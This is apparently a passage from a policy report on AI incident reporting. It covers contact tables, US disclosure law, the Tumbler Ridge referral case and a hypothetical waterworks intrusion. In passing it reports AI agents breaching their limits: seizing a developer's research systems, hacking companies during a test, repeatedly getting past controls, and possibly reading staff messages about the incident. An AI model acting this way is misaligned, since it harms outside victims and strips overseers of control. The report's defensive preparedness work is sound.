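Competition law limits what developers can arrange with each other. They can share how a user got past a filter, but they could face an antitrust case if they agreed to refuse a customer or discussed when each would release its next model. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to prevent this, and its members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as preparing countermeasures to a known threat. In an emergency, a developer should send its competitors the facts and let each decide alone whether to ban anyone.

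### The contact table

The table below is a starting point for an American developer. Its deadlines are internal targets for the first call. They don't replace the legal deadlines, which range from 24 hours to 15 days depending on the law and the harm.

| Incident | Trigger | First call | Second call | Deadline | If the agency is closed or silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Good reason to believe that a user has broken into an outside system or is about to | The organisation under attack | CISA and the FBI, or the national cyber agency abroad | 1 hour | CISA's regional adviser, then the state's emergency office |
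| Control incident | An agent has breached its limits and affected an outsider, or seized systems inside the company | The affected party, if there is one | CISA and the FBI after a break-in, then CAISSI and the NSA | 1 hour if the agent may be active or has left a way in, otherwise 24 hours | The company that hosts the affected system, and the state's emergency office |
| Biological suspicion | A trained reviewer can't find an innocent explanation | The FBI's weapons of mass destruction coordinator for the area | Local police if someone is in immediate danger, or the state health department and the CDC after a possible exposure | The same day, or at once if the user mentions materials or victims | The FBI's national tip line |
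| Foreign influence operation | Evidence that a foreign organisation is running accounts under false identities | FBI counterintelligence staff at the nearest field office | The social media companies and the people targeted | A week, or the same day for false voting or safety instructions | The second-call contacts, plus election officials if voting is affected |

The same four incidents need different channels and different people to approve the call.

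| Incident | Channel | Data in the first message | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Telephone, then an encrypted form or agreed secure address | The attacker's addresses, the systems he reached and the times | The security lead on duty |
| Control incident | Telephone, then a secure file transfer | What the agent did, whether it is still running, and what the developer doesn't know | The security lead on duty |
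| Biological suspicion | Telephone without technical details, then a route the FBI chooses | The nature of the concern, and the user's identity if the law allows | The biology reviewer and the safety lead on duty |
| Foreign influence operation | Written report, with a telephone call if it is urgent | Public posts, websites and the technical evidence linking them | The head of threat intelligence, after a check by a colleague with no stake in the subject |

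One person can decide to call about a break-in because a mistaken call wastes perhaps an hour of the recipient's time. Two people decide whether to make a biological report because it may bring armed officers to someone's home. A lawyer should be on call in every case, but the plan should tell staff to make the first call if the lawyer doesn't answer within, say, 20 minutes.

Contractors also have to follow the table. Fischer and Presta note that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. In a case like that, the developer and the laboratory might each assume that the other will call the victims. Their contract should specify who calls, and National Law Review recommends reviewing the notice and confidentiality clauses for this reason.

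### What a developer may tell the police about a user

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main American law on this subject, generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public to disclose the contents of those communications, and it restricts what they can tell the government about their customers. Courts haven't settled how far the law covers conversations with a chatbot, but a cautious developer will assume it covers them. The law defines contents to include the meaning of a message, so a developer can't avoid the rule by sending the police a summary.

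The law has an emergency exception that allows, but doesn't require, a company to disclose contents and customer records to a government body. To use it, the company must believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception originally required "immediate" danger, but Congress removed that word in 2002, so the developer doesn't need to believe that an attack is hours away.

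This exception clearly fits an intruder changing the chlorine dose at a waterworks, but it rarely fits the theft of a bank's database. In a case like the bank's, the developer can instead send the attacker's addresses and code under the 2015 cyber information-sharing law, if that law is in force. The developer must first remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat.

The biological case is harder. If the man in Ohio has asked about a pathogen on several evenings but hasn't mentioned materials or victims, a lawyer could reasonably doubt that there is an emergency. The developer's lawyers should decide now which facts would support a good-faith belief in an emergency, such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards combined with questions about spreading the pathogen. If the FBI has its own lead, it can require a company to preserve records for 90 days while it seeks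 a court order.

A developer responding to an incident at night could overlook two details of the Act. It allows a company to give customer records, though not the contents of communications, to private organisations, but a city-owned waterworks probably counts as a government body, so stricter rules apply. The Act's definition of a government body also covers only American ones, so a developer that wants to send a foreign user's conversations to police in the user's country may have to go through the FBI or find another legal basis.

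### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in June 2025, when it banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over conversations about violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was then its threshold for a referral. On 10 February 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

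Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers a referral. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It said it would get better at detecting banned users who come back, because it had discovered that the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have referred the first account under the new rules.

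No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned to their lawful owner. The best argument for a lower threshold is that OpenAI knew about the conversations and the police knew about the guns, and the two facts together were stronger evidence than either alone.

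A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Many people write violent fiction or tell a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on, and some of them are asking for help. If they expect a police visit, they may stop asking. A visit can also go badly, especially when officers expect an armed suspect.

OpenAI's new criteria are still better than the old ones because people rarely write out a complete plan. The Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI in March had been specific enough to meet the old criteria too. The difficult cases are the incomplete ones, and a developer can keep false alarms down in several ways:

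- A trained person reads the conversations before any referral, and looks for signs of fiction, research or a cry for help.
- One reviewer can refer an urgent case, but two people have to agree before the company bans someone for planning violence and tells nobody.
- The report gives only the relevant messages and explains why they might be innocent.
- The company counts its referrals and asks the police how many were useful, so that it can adjust the threshold.

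The second rule could have changed the June 2025 decision only if one of the two people had disagreed with it. But the rule would also have required OpenAI to write down its reasons, and someone could have reopened the case when the second account appeared.

### Making sure that someone answers

A contact table goes out of date quickly because people change jobs, agencies reorganise and governments shut down. In early 2026, SecurityWeek reported that CISA was working with 888 of its 2,341 staff because of a funding lapse at DHS that began on 14 February. CISA had planned to discuss its incident reporting rule with the information technology industry on 19 March (Byte Back, 2026). It couldn't hold that meeting or the others in the series (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026), so a developer that had counted on meeting CISA's staff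 there would have had to find another way to do so.

Each entry in the table should list a named officer, a deputy and a shared address that still works when both have left. The agency needs the same details from the developer. If an agency traces an attack to a developer's servers, its staff should be able to reach the security lead on duty without going through customer service.

**Out-of-hours numbers.** The developer should ask who answers at 3 am on a holiday, whether that person keeps working during a government shutdown, and what that person can do alone. It should list a switchboard that only takes messages until Monday as a fallback.

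**Secure channels.** The two sides should exchange encryption keys and test a file transfer in advance. They also need a way to verify callers, because a caller could be using a cloned voice. The simplest check is to hang up and call back on the number in the table. A developer should keep a printed copy of the table and some telephones that don't depend on its own network, because AI agents that gain control of its systems might be able to read messages about the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained wide control of its research systems.

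Some of a developer's staff should hold security clearances, because an agency may know that a foreign service is behind an account but be unable to tell anyone without one. A government body has to sponsor employees for clearance, and the process can take months, so the developer should apply for at least two people in security and one in biology before it needs them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends sharing critical information about unreleased models with cleared staff and relevant agencies, and developing emergency procedures with governments.

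**Prepared templates.** CISA's *Sharing Cyber Event Information* lists ten things to report, including the date and time, the location, the type of activity, a detailed account and who else has been told. Including that last item saves each agency from asking the others. An AI developer should add whether an agent is still running and which statements in the report come only from a model. A subject line such as "break-in by our AI agent" would prevent the confusion that slowed Services Australia.

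Templates would be more useful if countries agreed on them. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot that would start with common categories of incident and then work out how to exchange information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. If the pilot goes ahead, a developer could use the same form to report an incident to the Australian and Canadian governments.

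Someone should call each contact number every three months, both day and night, after telling the agency to expect tests. The caller should record how long it takes to reach a person who can act. A test email to Services Australia's public mailbox would have shown in advance that staff checked it only once a day.

**Joint exercises.** NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They can be simple. In-Q-Tel's role-play about a failing AI system takes 60 minutes. A useful exercise would include a victim who has never heard of the developer and an agency that doesn't answer the phone.

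Conferences are a weaker substitute, though they're a good place to find contacts. At NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incident management, a Hugging Face employee sat on a panel about who should do what when AI agents cause incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI still took four days to connect the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents.

### When a report becomes evidence

An honest report may say what failed, when staff noticed and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use these details to establish what a company knew and when. American developers face a real risk of this. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force includes the FBI, which the contact table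 lists as a first or second call in three of its four rows and as a contact for break-ins by AI agents in the fourth.

The White House has sent mixed signals about companies' liability. In October, Jay Clayton, who leads its Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," MeriTalk reported. The Force later advised agencies to limit companies' liability, but only for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report that Shorouk News relayed. The advice doesn't stop a victim from suing.

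A developer can reduce the risk by keeping analysis out of the first report, which should cover what happened and what the recipient needs to do. Lawyers can direct a separate investigation into why it happened, which may let the company keep some of that work confidential, although National Law Review notes that the October 2026 federal practices don't address this. The confidentiality of legal advice doesn't cover the underlying facts. A court can order the company to reveal that its agent entered a server on 19 June, so the company gains little by hiding the date from the server's owner.

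#### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants reporting systems to cover near-misses and encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. The two proposals depend on each other because a company has little reason to volunteer a near-miss, which outsiders may never discover, if the report can lead to a penalty.

In aviation, for example, American pilots can report near-misses to NASA, which isn't their regulator and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

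An AI version could work similarly. CAISSI could receive near-miss reports, and regulators could promise not to use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that sent it, though they could still use facts they found elsewhere. OpenAI's alerts of May and June 2026 would have suited this channel, and CAISSI staff might have asked why agents kept getting past their controls.

The Frontier Model Forum worries that too many reports would hide the serious ones, which is a reason to keep near-miss reports out of the emergency channel, where someone has to read each message immediately. It would also make sense to begin with a few categories of near miss, such as agents that reach the internet when they shouldn't. Developers can't yet rely on any such promise to protect them from private lawsuits, because Congress would have to act first.

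### A mixed incident, hour by hour

The following hypothetical case begins on a Saturday night at a developer in San Francisco and involves a waterworks in Ohio, where it is three hours later.

| San Francisco time | What the developer learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 12.10 am | A customer's coding agent has logged in to a control server at a city-owned waterworks | The security lead on duty opens the cyber misuse row |
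| 12.20 am | The server's replies look like those of real pumps | She calls the waterworks' night operator while two colleagues call CISA and the FBI |
| 12.35 am | On the customer's orders, the agent lowers the chlorine dose | She suspends the account, and the operator takes manual control |
| 1 am | CISA's number still rings unanswered | Her colleague reaches CISA's regional adviser, who starts warning other utilities |
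| 2 am | The agent also entered a pump maintenance company's server, which the customer's messages don't mention | She opens the control incident row and calls that company |
| 3.30 am | The customer had earlier asked which germs survive in poorly treated water | A biology reviewer joins her, and the FBI brings in its weapons of mass destruction coordinator |
| 4 am | The waterworks finds that the dose was low for 15 minutes | She calls the state health department and the CDC |
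| 6 am | The customer had drafted posts from imaginary residents who accuse the city of hiding an outbreak | She sends the drafts to the city and the social media companies |
| 9 am | Lawyers confirm which legal deadlines apply | Staff send written reports to CISA, the FBI, CAISSI and the NSA |
| 2 pm | Engineers find a file in which the customer told the agent to enter the maintenance company's server | She corrects the report to CAISSI and the NSA |

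At 12.20 am, the FBI agent asks her to leave the account open so that investigators can trace the customer. She agrees to wait as long as the AI agent only reads settings. Once the dose changes, people could get sick, so she suspends the account without asking again. Because of that danger, the emergency exception allows her to send the FBI the customer's name and conversations, and it also covers what she tells the city's waterworks. She doesn't share the answers about germs by phone, but sends them later by the route the coordinator chooses.

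The health department and the waterworks decide together whether residents should boil their water. The developer can't judge that from its logs because it doesn't know how much chlorine was already in the pipes. But it can tell them exactly when the agent changed the dose, which might otherwise take the waterworks' engineers hours to reconstruct.

The foreign influence row doesn't apply to the drafts because nothing links the customer to a foreign organisation. She still sends the drafts to the city, since a false rumour of an outbreak could drown out a real instruction to boil water. The FBI already has the conversations and can look for anyone behind him.

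The afternoon's discovery showed that the agent had followed the customer's instructions throughout, so classifying the event as a control incident at 2 am was wrong. But the maintenance company had to change its passwords either way, and by then it had been doing so for 12 hours.
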